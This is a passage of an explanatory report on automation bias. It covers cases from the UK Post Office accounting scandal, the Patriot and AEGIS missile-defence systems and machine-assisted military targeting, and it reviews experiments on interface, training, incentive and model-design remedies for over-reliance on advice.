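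Courts also receive computer output as evidence. CSET describes how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. The system did not use AI. Its users accepted its figures despite substantial evidence of errors, which meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

A court trying one sub-postmaster saw a single shortfall, which theft could plausibly explain. The improbable number of apparent thefts was visible only across many cases, and the Post Office was better placed than any single court to notice it. A researcher quoted by CSET blames the scandal on a "gross failure of management", not the technology. If managers had their own reasons to defend the system, misplaced trust in a computer does not fully explain why they accepted its figures.

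### Two missile-defence systems

The best-known military cases concern the US Army's Patriot system and the US Navy's AEGIS system. Both find aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them as friendly, hostile or unknown, and guide missiles to shoot them down. They classified a radar track from its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an automatic identification signal, without using machine learning. The cases therefore provide no evidence about errors learned from data, but they show how two organisations treated similar automation.

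Both systems can work at several levels of automation. At the lowest, people identify each track themselves. At a middle level, the system picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire, which makes it a decision-support system. At the highest, it fires by itself unless somebody stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default. According to CSET, training relied on rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged operators to trust it without question. In at least one of these incidents, Patriot was operating at its middle level of automation and a person confirmed an attack on a track the system had wrongly identified, which is a commission error in the strict sense.

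Operators had a reason to act fast that did not depend on blind trust. Suppose a crew believes that a missile would kill 30 people on the ground if it got through, while firing on a friendly aircraft would kill two. Let p be the probability that the target is a missile. Counting only deaths, the crew should fire if

30p > 2(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 2/32, or about 6%. A crew that thought the system's warning had only a 10% chance of being right would still save lives on average by accepting it. But the sum applies only when there is no time to find out more. If another look at the screen could settle the question before the missile arrived, the crew should take it, and drills that reward speed discourage exactly that.

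The Navy gave people a larger role in identifying radar tracks. Several sailors work on each track, and they can identify it by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might not be working properly.

Scepticism did not prevent the worst accident involving either system. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had received warnings of an attack, reported a descending military aircraft. This was under-reliance, since the crew failed to use correct information from the system.

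The Navy's manual also shows that doubting a machine doesn't always make people more careful. Its rule was that sailors should assume a contact was an enemy if they could not get a correct identification signal and time was short. A sailor following that rule would not be trusting the equipment, but she might still shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft whose signal had failed.

CSET uses the comparison to argue that an organisation's rules and training can create a bias towards the machine or the human. The documents support this as a description of the two services. The comparison is weak evidence about accidents, because it rests on a handful of incidents 15 years apart, in different wars and on different equipment, and nobody has calculated how often each service's crews accepted wrong identifications. The incidents also involved far more deaths under the Navy's approach.

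### Software designed without its operators

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for the causes earlier, in how the military develops software. He argues that accounts like CSET's begin after a system has reached the troops, when its designers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. The US military usually buys software by the waterfall model, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the program, and operators try it near the end, when changes are expensive. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributes 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

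Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. Operators get confusing screens, designers fail to foresee how people will use the system, and known faults stay in place because it is too late to correct them. For example, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, tested an early Patriot interface and found it so sensitive that, he recalled, an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for it and sent it into the field.

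In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The software's timing became less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

At Dhahran, the system failed to track a missile and gave operators no advice to accept or check, so the failure was not automation bias. It supports Ding's claim that poor contact between designers and users causes accidents, but only the confusing screens help explain why people follow wrong advice. A display that hides the relevant facts makes advice harder to check, so even a well-trained and suspicious operator may not find the contrary evidence in time.

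On this view, software can meet every technical requirement and still fail its users. Ding therefore reads the *Vincennes*, one of his four cases, differently from CSET, which emphasises that AEGIS worked correctly and the crew misread it under stress. Ding accepts that human error played a part, but he answers explanations of this kind by arguing that the way such systems were developed "set end-users up to fail".

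The two accounts of the Patriot shootdowns are easier to combine than to choose between. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, blamed a chain of failures, including the Army's operating philosophy and protocols as well as the displays and software. Separating the two accounts would require putting crews with different training in front of the same display, and crews with the same training in front of different displays, then counting the wrong identifications each group confirmed.

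### Human review of machine-generated targets

Armed forces now use machine learning to help choose targets. The US military's Maven Smart System identifies targets by combining computer vision with data from many sources. Kahn and colleagues report that a 20-person team in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven before 2026, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

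If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person in the small team was responsible for 100 times as many. Staffing figures don't show whether the software took over mostly clerical work, leaving people free to examine each target, or also took over some of the examination.

The same uncertainty applies to the US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command used Maven extensively, and information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. These accounts concern speed and are not based on official measurements. Determining whether commanders over-relied on the system would require knowing how many of its proposed targets were wrong and how many of those the reviewers rejected.

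Israel's use of two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, is more controversial. The Israeli military is known to have used them to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants, but how carefully people reviewed the results is disputed. Early reports claimed that reviewers of Lavender's output had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

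They make this correction in a footnote without examining the evidence on either side, so it does not settle the dispute. It would also leave open whether an error comes from the reviewer's own judgment or from her orders. If commanders decide that a certain probability of a correct identification is good enough, a reviewer who approves a target above that level is following orders. Kahn and colleagues attribute such errors to the organisation rather than to automation bias in the individual. The person wrongly identified as a combatant is in the same danger either way, and giving the reviewer more time would help only if she were allowed to apply a stricter standard.

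Ukraine's forces use systems such as Delta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and make recommendations. Armed forces have used such tools in three recent wars, and some soldiers now routinely review machine-generated recommendations, though this is not evidence of how well they do so.

Experiments with future officers fill only a little of this gap. The West Point cadets, who made fewer commission errors than members of the public, were also less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than people. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that it was still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to how often they changed their answers.

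Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a tested system is sensible, but the description in the experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets therefore relied on an assurance they could not check, and an officer given the same assurance about a poor system may follow its advice for the same reason. The cadets also got 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 52% for the public, and they worked without the distractions of battle.

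### Time, feedback, blame and the freedom to refuse

Working conditions differ between the three settings in ways that could affect how people treat advice, even if the software were equally accurate.

| | Public agencies | Courts | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often enough to open the file, unless the caseload is heavy | Limited by the hearing, but the judge can ask questions | Very little in missile defence; disputed for the review of targets in Gaza |
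| Feedback on errors | Scarce, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained | Only for defendants whom the judge releases | Investigations after friendly fire; much less certain after a strike on a wrong target |
| Who bears the blame | The agency or employer, and sometimes the official | The judge, mainly for a release that ends badly | The crew at first, though commanders set the rules and contractors built the software |
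| Freedom to refuse | Real on paper, but the employer's guidelines or a supervisor may limit it | Wide where the score is only advice | Depends on the mode and orders; in automatic mode, a person can only stop the system |

The amount of time a person has to check a tool's output matters less than what they can learn in that time. Allegheny's call screeners could hear an allegation that their tool did not take into account. The Dutch benefits officials could not have learned why the risk model had selected a family's file by spending more time on it. A Patriot operator lacked both time and information, because he had only seconds to decide and a poor display.

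The freedom to reject a system's advice also means little to people who expect to suffer for doing so. A caseworker who overrules a high fraud score may have to explain herself if the claim turns out to be fraudulent, and an air-defence crew that ignores a warning of a real missile may die.

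## Which changes to advice, interface and training help?

Many users accept bad advice that they are free to refuse. Designers can change what these users see and when, and employers can change how they train and pay them. A better interface will not help users who expect to be penalized for overruling the machine.

A remedy that makes people accept less wrong advice may also make them reject more correct advice, so the first effect alone does not show that the remedy works. Suppose the tumour-cell program is right on 88 of 100 slides, and a new screen raises the pathologist's accuracy on the other 12 by 20 percentage points. On average, she gets 2.4 more of those slides right. If the screen also lowers her accuracy on the 88 by three percentage points, she gets about 2.6 more of them wrong, and her overall accuracy falls slightly.

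### Making users think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes users think before they can accept advice, to stop them from using it as a shortcut. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such rules with 199 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with reasons. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice or saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the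 advice and the reasons immediately.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice right away picked the same wrong ingredient as the AI 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

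Forcing made no significant difference over all the questions. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with forcing and 72% without. Buçinca and colleagues did not test that difference, but it would explain the overall result. A gain of 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong adds about 4.8 points to the average, and a loss of 5 points on the rest subtracts about 3.8.

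The rules add very different amounts of time. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes over 100 cases, while a button adds almost none. The experiment found no significant difference in their effectiveness, though it could have missed a modest one.

Participants rated the forcing screens as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that let its staff choose their preferred design could therefore end up with the one where they catch the fewest AI mistakes.

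Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mainly help people who were already doing well. They divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effort, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, a change that was not significant. However, the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed, because both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient to remove (21 and 17 points). The people who enjoy effort were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing screens significantly less than the ordinary ones.

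### When do explanations help?

Explanations, which developers often hope will expose bad answers, generally made people more likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong, in a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. One reason may be the form the explanations took. For beer and book reviews, the software highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer, and about three in ten of the participants who mentioned using the highlights said they used them to read faster. One beer review began with praise and ended with criticism, so a reader who stopped at the highlighted opening would have missed the evidence against the software's answer.

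For the law-school questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for whichever answer the AI gave, and a good argument makes a wrong answer more convincing. But on the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on the reviews.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that an explanation helps when it makes the AI's suggestion easier to check. They tested this in maze experiments with paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, which was wrong a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which crossed a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

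In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, a line showing the software's suggested route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50, the line made people accept wrong exits less often. Following a line through a large maze takes much less effort than searching for the way out, but a small maze is easy to solve without help. When the software described the route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits no less often than with no explanation, presumably because matching the words to the maze took too much work.

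In an exploratory test with only 15 people, the highlighted line through the maze turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. People also valued easier explanations more. In another experiment, participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and also getting an explanation, for fewer credits. They were willing to give up about 19 more credits for the highlighted line than for written directions.

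In the large mazes, the highlighted line also raised overall accuracy. Most of the AI's suggestions were right, so the line did not simply make people reject more advice. But a route through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because a line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Highlighted words in a review do not prove the AI's answer. The outlines on a slide let a pathologist check part of the answer. She can see that the program has outlined a healthy cell by mistake, but the outlines do not show her the tumour cells it has missed.

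### Does it help to display the system's confidence?

Even users who know how often a system errs may not know which answers to doubt. A confidence figure addresses this problem. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 90 of the participants whose comments they analysed said they had used the AI's confidence. About a quarter of these described a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%, below which they were likely to distrust the advice. This is roughly how a user in the accept-or-solve model would behave.

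People who saw the advice and the confidence figure judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. But every group that received advice also saw the confidence figure, so the experiment does not show how much the figure contributed. Buçinca and colleagues gave one comparison group a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure, and that group did no better than people who saw the explanation alone.

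Doubting the AI's answer helps only if the user can find a better one. Bansal and colleagues tested a display that explained only the AI's top answer when its confidence was high, and its top two when its confidence was low. People agreed with the uncertain advice less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Designers can also leave out the verdict and show users the information they need to reach their own. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an assistant that checks facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The assistant searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them, and gives a verdict and a confidence figure. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 paid online participants each.

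The results below are for 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or less. Its verdicts on these sentences were right 60.5% of the time. The table compares each group's accuracy with that of people who checked the sentences unaided.

| What participants saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3% compared with 71.3%) | No significant difference (64.0% compared with 61.5%) |
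| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Verdict alone | Better | No significant difference |
| Search results alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Only the quotations significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right, but the fuller display misled them when the verdict was wrong, despite several on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading. The confidence figure was fairly accurate and fairly low on all these sentences, but people who saw it next to a verdict still did worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong.

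The best display probably depends on how accurate the system is. If a system is right in nearly every case, leaving out its verdict deprives users of correct advice far more often than it protects them from wrong advice. Jain and colleagues found that the display that worked best on these doubtful sentences was not the best for the full set of 1,918.

Whether a display helps also depends on the user's skill. In a later round, after many participants had gained practice, average unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the display with verdict, reasoning and confidence now lowered accuracy. A laboratory that tests a display on trainees may therefore need to test it again once they have become specialists.

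Software can also highlight a few facts about the case itself. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) model an algorithm that has access to every feature of a case and shows the user a limited number of them, with no prediction. The user can verify each fact, but the selection may still mislead her. Suppose a program divides a slide into ten equal regions and highlights the three with the highest shares of tumour cells, at 60%, 50% and 40%. The other seven average 10%, so the true share for the slide is 22%. If the pathologist takes the highlighted regions as typical, she will estimate 50% and wrongly place the sample above the 25% threshold.

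Guo and Spiess call a user naive if she takes the highlighted facts at face value, and sophisticated if she allows for how the algorithm chose them. They show that a selection rule designed for sophisticated users can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and recommend simple rules that work for both. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the loss from wrong estimates by more than half compared with always showing the same features. It also did better than showing all 43 available features, because an extra fact can mislead more than it helps.

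That simulation used mathematical models of users, so it does not show how people would respond. A real pathologist can look at the rest of the slide, but highlights might discourage her from doing so.

### Questions and counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools for people who trust a system too much. A reflection machine shows users questions about the advice before they act on it. A doctor might see questions about why the system reached its diagnosis, what else could explain the symptoms, or what information the system might have overlooked. A defeater shows a reason to doubt the advice. If a system diagnoses condition A from a scan, the defeater might display laboratory results that are more typical of condition B.

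Jovchevski and colleagues do not test either tool on users. They acknowledge that doctors might answer the questions mechanically, that too many objections could overload them, and that emergencies leave no time for reflection. They also argue that users are less likely to defer to the reflection machine itself, because it asks questions instead of stating facts. This argument is only partly convincing, because a question such as "Have you considered condition B?" also suggests an answer.

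Defeaters could also lead users to reject good advice. Suppose the tumour-cell program is wrong on 10 of 100 slides, and a defeater appears on 8 of those 10 and on 18 of the other 90. More than two-thirds of the warnings then accompany correct advice. A pathologist who reversed the program's answer whenever she saw a warning would correct 8 mistakes and introduce 18.

The opposing arguments in the fact-checking experiment are the closest test of the idea among these studies. People who saw a case for each side were not misled when the assistant was wrong, but they gained nothing when it was right. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues in which such arguments reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. To do better, a defeater would have to appear mostly when the advice is wrong, which requires the software to predict its own mistakes with some accuracy.

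### Paying people to check

If people accept advice to save effort, an employer can pay them for the effort. Holstein and colleagues calculate how large the payment should be. Suppose the pathologist receives a bonus b whenever she solves a case herself and gets it right. Solving is then worth an extra P_H × b on average, where P_H is her chance of being right. The bonus exactly cancels her effort, c, when

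b = c / P_H

With an effort of 0.5 and an accuracy of 92%, the bonus is about 0.54. With this bonus, she would accept the program's answer only if the program were at least as accurate as she is.

In the photograph-labelling experiment, the group without a bonus earned 6 pence for each correct label. The other two groups earned 3 pence, plus a bonus if they chose to label the image themselves and got it right. The bonus was 3 pence on every image for one group, and 6 pence only on images where the classifier's confidence was low for the other. The table compares the three groups.

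| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus on low-confidence images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels accepted where the classifier does better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy on those images | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Labels accepted where people do better than the classifier | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy on those images | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

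Both bonuses made people less willing to accept the classifier's label, even on images it classified better than they did. Holstein and colleagues call this under-reliance, but accuracy on those images went up. Many participants seem to have entered the classifier's label themselves just to collect the bonus, so they had not really rejected its advice.

The overall differences in accuracy are about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, differences that small would normally be far from statistically significant. Holstein and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but these seem to depend on how their analysis weighted the participants.

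The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They completed an average of 23.6 images in five minutes, compared with 25.4 without a bonus, and reported a greater mental load. Multiplying these figures by the average accuracy in each condition gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 without it. The bonus may make sense if each mistake is serious, but probably not if the aim is to process as many cases as possible.

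Paying people more for correct answers, regardless of how they reach them, avoids the incentive to pretend. In a maze experiment with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and people accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. This result does not show whether they also rejected more correct exits.

Non-monetary rewards may work similarly if they depend on accuracy or overall performance. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and her co-workers in which people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for either of these, but not when they were accountable for another part of the job, tracking a target. Imposed accountability did not significantly help Mosier's pilots, so the benefit for professionals is uncertain.

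Rewarding accuracy requires someone to know the right answer. A laboratory could mix slides with confirmed tumour percentages into the normal workload and base the reward on those. It could also use the same slides for training.

### Experiencing errors or hearing about them

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated industrial plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, the researchers made the aid miss faults for some participants and only told the others that failures might occur.

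Participants who had experienced the misses were less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses and made just as many commission errors. People who had seen the aid fail to raise an alarm seem to have learned not to rely on the absence of an alarm, without learning to question what the aid told them. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a real effect on commission errors.

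If training is this specific, a pathologist would need to practise both on slides where the program gives a wrong percentage and on slides where it overlooks tumour cells. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", but the result for omission errors suggests that training can at least reduce it.

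Tests with machine-learning systems are consistent with this. A tutorial by Gaole He and colleagues that showed people an AI could be wrong had no significant overall effect on reliance, whereas a lesson by Chiang and colleagues on where a model errs reduced over-reliance in unfamiliar cases. Neither study repeated Bahner's test with a newer system, because neither compared people who had experienced planted errors with people who had only received a warning.

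Warnings are easy to add and sometimes increase checking, as they did in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment with a hiring dashboard. But in the fact-checking experiment, wrong verdicts still misled people who had been warned, and a warning did not protect the students in Skitka's experiment from automation bias.

Planted errors may also teach people to expect too many mistakes. If six of 20 training slides have a wrong estimate, a pathologist may come to expect errors on 30% of slides. If the program is wrong on only 2%, she could reject much good advice. Trainers could reduce this risk by telling her the true error rate and planting errors on the kinds of slide where the program fails. The published summary of Bahner's experiment reports no effect on the acceptance of correct advice.

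### Do the remedies work with professionals?

The findings on cognitive forcing, bonuses, displayed confidence, evidence without a verdict, and explanations that make checking easier come from paid online participants who knew little about the task and had little to lose from a mistake. Specialists may need less help to spot a wrong answer, as the senior radiology residents did in the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues. A remedy could then improve specialists' decisions less, but would take just as much of their time.

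Some studies of professionals used similar procedures without testing them as remedies. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians had to answer each question before they saw GPT-4's advice, which is one of the forcing rules Buçinca and colleagues tested. Their accuracy still rose, so committing to an answer did not stop them from using good advice. But the trial had no group that saw the advice immediately and included no deliberately wrong advice.

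The physicians in Qazi's trial had all taken a course on AI and chose when to consult the language model, much like the participants who had to click a button. Wrong suggestions still misled them, so the course and the choice together did not eliminate automation bias, although they may have reduced it.

The Colorado child-welfare teams came closest to training with planted errors, because they practised on cases where the score was misleading. But all the teams had this practice, so it may not explain why they later did not follow the scores closely. An agency introducing a scoring tool could test the effect of practice by giving the cases to half of its teams first, then comparing how each half responds to right and wrong scores.

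## What can be changed in the model, the organisation and the law?

Training and better screen design help a user judge advice she has already received. Developers can act earlier by changing what the model learns or which cases it answers. Her employer and the law influence whether she has the time and freedom to reject the model's advice.

### Training a model for its user

A less accurate model can sometimes be more useful to its user, so Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the joint payoff of model and user. They start with a model trained for accuracy. For each training case, they compare the model's confidence with the lowest confidence at which the user would accept its answer, P_H − c / (B + L). Above that threshold, the case's score depends on the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Below it, the user solves the case herself, so the score is her own expected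 payoff, whatever the model's answer. They then adjust the model to raise the total score, and repeat.

The procedure needs to start from a trained model. When a model has low confidence in a case, a small change to its answer leaves the score the same, so the case doesn't show the procedure how to adjust the model. An untrained model has low confidence in most cases, so when Bansal and colleagues started with one, the score did not improve.

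On a credit-risk dataset, the procedure produced a model that had low confidence on every case, so the user had to solve them all. The original model was right 73% of the time, but the simulated user, who made no mistakes, had a lower expected payoff with it (0.487) than without it (0.5). Her earned payoff, which scores each accepted answer as right or wrong and still subtracts her effort on the cases she solves, was higher with the original model (0.575) than without it (0.5). Developers using this method to decide whether to offer advice would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they chose.

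### Letting the model hand over cases

In that design, the user decides which cases to solve herself, whereas in learning to defer, the model decides. Training compares the expected loss from the model's answer with the expected loss from the person's, counting the time she spends as part of her loss, and the model learns to withhold its answer when the person's loss is smaller. The tumour-cell program could answer on familiar slides, where it is right 97% of the time, and pass slides from other laboratories to the pathologist, who is right on 92% of them. She would not see the program's percentage for those slides, so she could not accept a wrong one.

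This prevents commission errors only on the slides the program hands over. It would still be wrong on 3% of familiar slides, and a pathologist who knows that it hands over the difficult ones has less reason to check the rest. The program also has to detect which slides are unfamiliar. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that systems often can't assess their own limits. Some can't hand over a case even when they register high uncertainty.

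An agency can also restrict which decisions a system may make. In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers injuries regardless of fault, was preparing a system that could approve simple claims but not decline any. Staff would decide the rest. A wrong approval costs the scheme money, but no injured person loses cover because of the software alone.

The referral could still influence staff. The corporation accepts about 96% of claims. If the system approved 80 of every 100 claims and referred the other 20, including all four that deserved refusal, staff would correctly refuse a fifth of the claims they saw. They might then come to treat a referral as a sign that something was wrong.

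### Designing for the cases people delegate

Sometimes a person hands over a task without reviewing the result, as when she lets a shopping agent buy something for her. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines how to design a system for this use. The user and the agent have different information. She knows what kind of purchase she is making, and the agent has data on the market. Each must act the same way in cases it cannot tell apart.

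The table adapts their worked example. The first four rows give the highest price worth paying for each kind of purchase in each state of the market. All 16 combinations are equally likely. The user knows the row, and the agent has data only on the column.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
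| Purchase D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Price set by an agent designed for all four | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| Price set by an agent designed for A, B and D | 5.33 | 2.67 | 40 | 0 |

The user never needs help with purchase C, because the right price is always 40. She delegates A, B and D whether the designer averages each column over all four purchases or leaves C out, but leaving C out reduces the average squared error of the pair from 54.5 to 5.3. When each agent handles all 16 cases alone, the one whose averages leave out C does worse than the other (268 compared with 202).

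A designer could look for such a system by building one to handle all cases, seeing which cases people delegate, rebuilding it for those, and repeating. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process settles on a design that small changes can't improve, but that design isn't always the best one. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general, although they give efficient methods for some special versions of the problem. In their simulations, the process often worked quite well.

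They did not test the idea on people, and in their model, users know whether they or the agent will do better on each kind of case. Specialisation makes that assumption more important, because a specialised agent can do more harm than a general one when a user misjudges which cases to delegate. If the user delegated purchase C by mistake, her average squared error would be 590 with the general agent and 1,049 with the specialised one.

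### Limiting how often advice does harm

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, try to limit negative consultations directly. Their method controls how often the system's list of possible answers leaves out a right answer that the person already had. A second limit controls how often the system fails to supply a right answer that the person lacked. The procedure has four steps:

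1. The person gives a shortlist of possible answers.
2. The system estimates the probability of every possible answer and replies with its own list. It applies one cut-off to answers on the person's shortlist and another to the rest.
3. The two exchange messages and revise their lists until the person stops.
4. Once the truth is known, the system adjusts both cut-offs. If it left out a right answer that the person had, it becomes more willing to keep the person's answers. If not, it becomes slightly less willing.

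The sizes of these adjustments enforce the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the step size is 0.1. After a harmful omission, the cut-off loosens by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and after any other case it tightens by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. One omission therefore balances 19 other cases, a rate of 1 in 20. The guarantee holds however the person behaves, but it is weaker over fewer cases. With these settings, the rate of harmful omissions can't exceed 16% over the first 100 cases or 6.1% over the first 1,000.

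The 5% is a share of all cases, but the system can do this kind of harm only when the person's shortlist contains the right answer. If that is true half the time, the system may leave the right answer out in up to 10% of those cases. The guarantee also covers only the system's list, so a person may still abandon a right answer that both lists contain.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on synthetic patient records, with one language model playing the doctor and another the adviser. They then ran 1,000 interactions in which 50 online participants counted shapes in cluttered pictures. Participants saw a picture for one second, guessed a range of three numbers, saw the system's list, looked again for half a second and revised their guess.

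In one version of the system, people whose first range was right abandoned the right number 35.3% of the time when the system left it out, compared with 5.1% when the system included it. This gap may be partly because the system left out the right number on harder pictures. A comparison between randomly assigned groups provides better evidence. People assigned to a version with a 30% limit abandoned right answers more often than those assigned to one with a 5% limit.

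No clinicians took part, and the method needs the true answer after each case. A pathology laboratory that learns the true answer for only a few of its slides could use only those slides to adjust the cut-offs.

### Testing for a forbidden target

None of these methods helps if the recorded outcome is the wrong one. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test of whether a model predicts something it should not, such as an applicant's race. It compares this forbidden target with one or more acceptable outcomes:

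1. Developers choose the forbidden target and the acceptable outcomes before testing.
2. On a set of cases held back for the purpose, they convert the model's scores into probabilities separately for each outcome. This reveals information about race, for instance, even if the model was not trained to predict it.
3. On further cases, they calculate how far each probability was from what happened, and rank the outcomes from best to worst predicted in each case.
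4. They shuffle the ranks within cases many times to see how often chance alone would make the forbidden target look as badly predicted as it did.
5. The model passes if that is rare enough. If developers test several models or forbidden targets, the standard becomes stricter.

Coston applied the test to a model that used admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which it predicted better than any other outcome for 91% of applicants. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed.

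Group size could account for much of this result, because 93% of applicants in the data were white. After the conversion in step 2, a model with no information about race would give everyone a 93% chance of being white. That is close to the truth for every white applicant, whereas a 50% chance of having above-median grades is not close to the truth for anyone. A model that has no information about race could therefore fail the test.

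Another measure, which does not depend on group size, supports the finding for the first model. The model scores a randomly chosen white applicant higher than a randomly chosen non-white applicant 89% of the time. It scores an applicant with above-median first-year grades higher than one with below-median grades only 63% of the time. The case against the second model is weaker, since its scores had a correlation with race of only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the first.

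Coston also tested COMPAS, the reoffending score, and could not establish that it predicts rearrest better than it predicts being under 25. She treats a failed test as inconclusive because the sample may be too small. The study used existing data and involved no human users, so it can't show whether people would rely differently on a model that passed the test.

### Who defines the problem?

If a model keeps failing even when it has enough data, Coston recommends that developers reconsider the problem they gave it, including whether that problem suits prediction at all. The people who work with a system or live with its decisions can often see what the developers left out. A child-welfare screener could have told them that news of a grandmother moving in comes by telephone and does not appear in any record. A claimant could explain why honest people in her situation miss deadlines.

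EDPS recommends involving workers' representatives and affected communities in designing such systems, and collecting their complaints afterwards through appeals, surveys and anonymous reports. It cites no trial of whether this reduces over-reliance. Complaints also give a one-sided record of errors, because people wrongly granted a benefit seldom appeal. A claimant in the heavily inspected district cannot know that the other district has had no inspections, so somebody has to combine the complaints and compare the districts.

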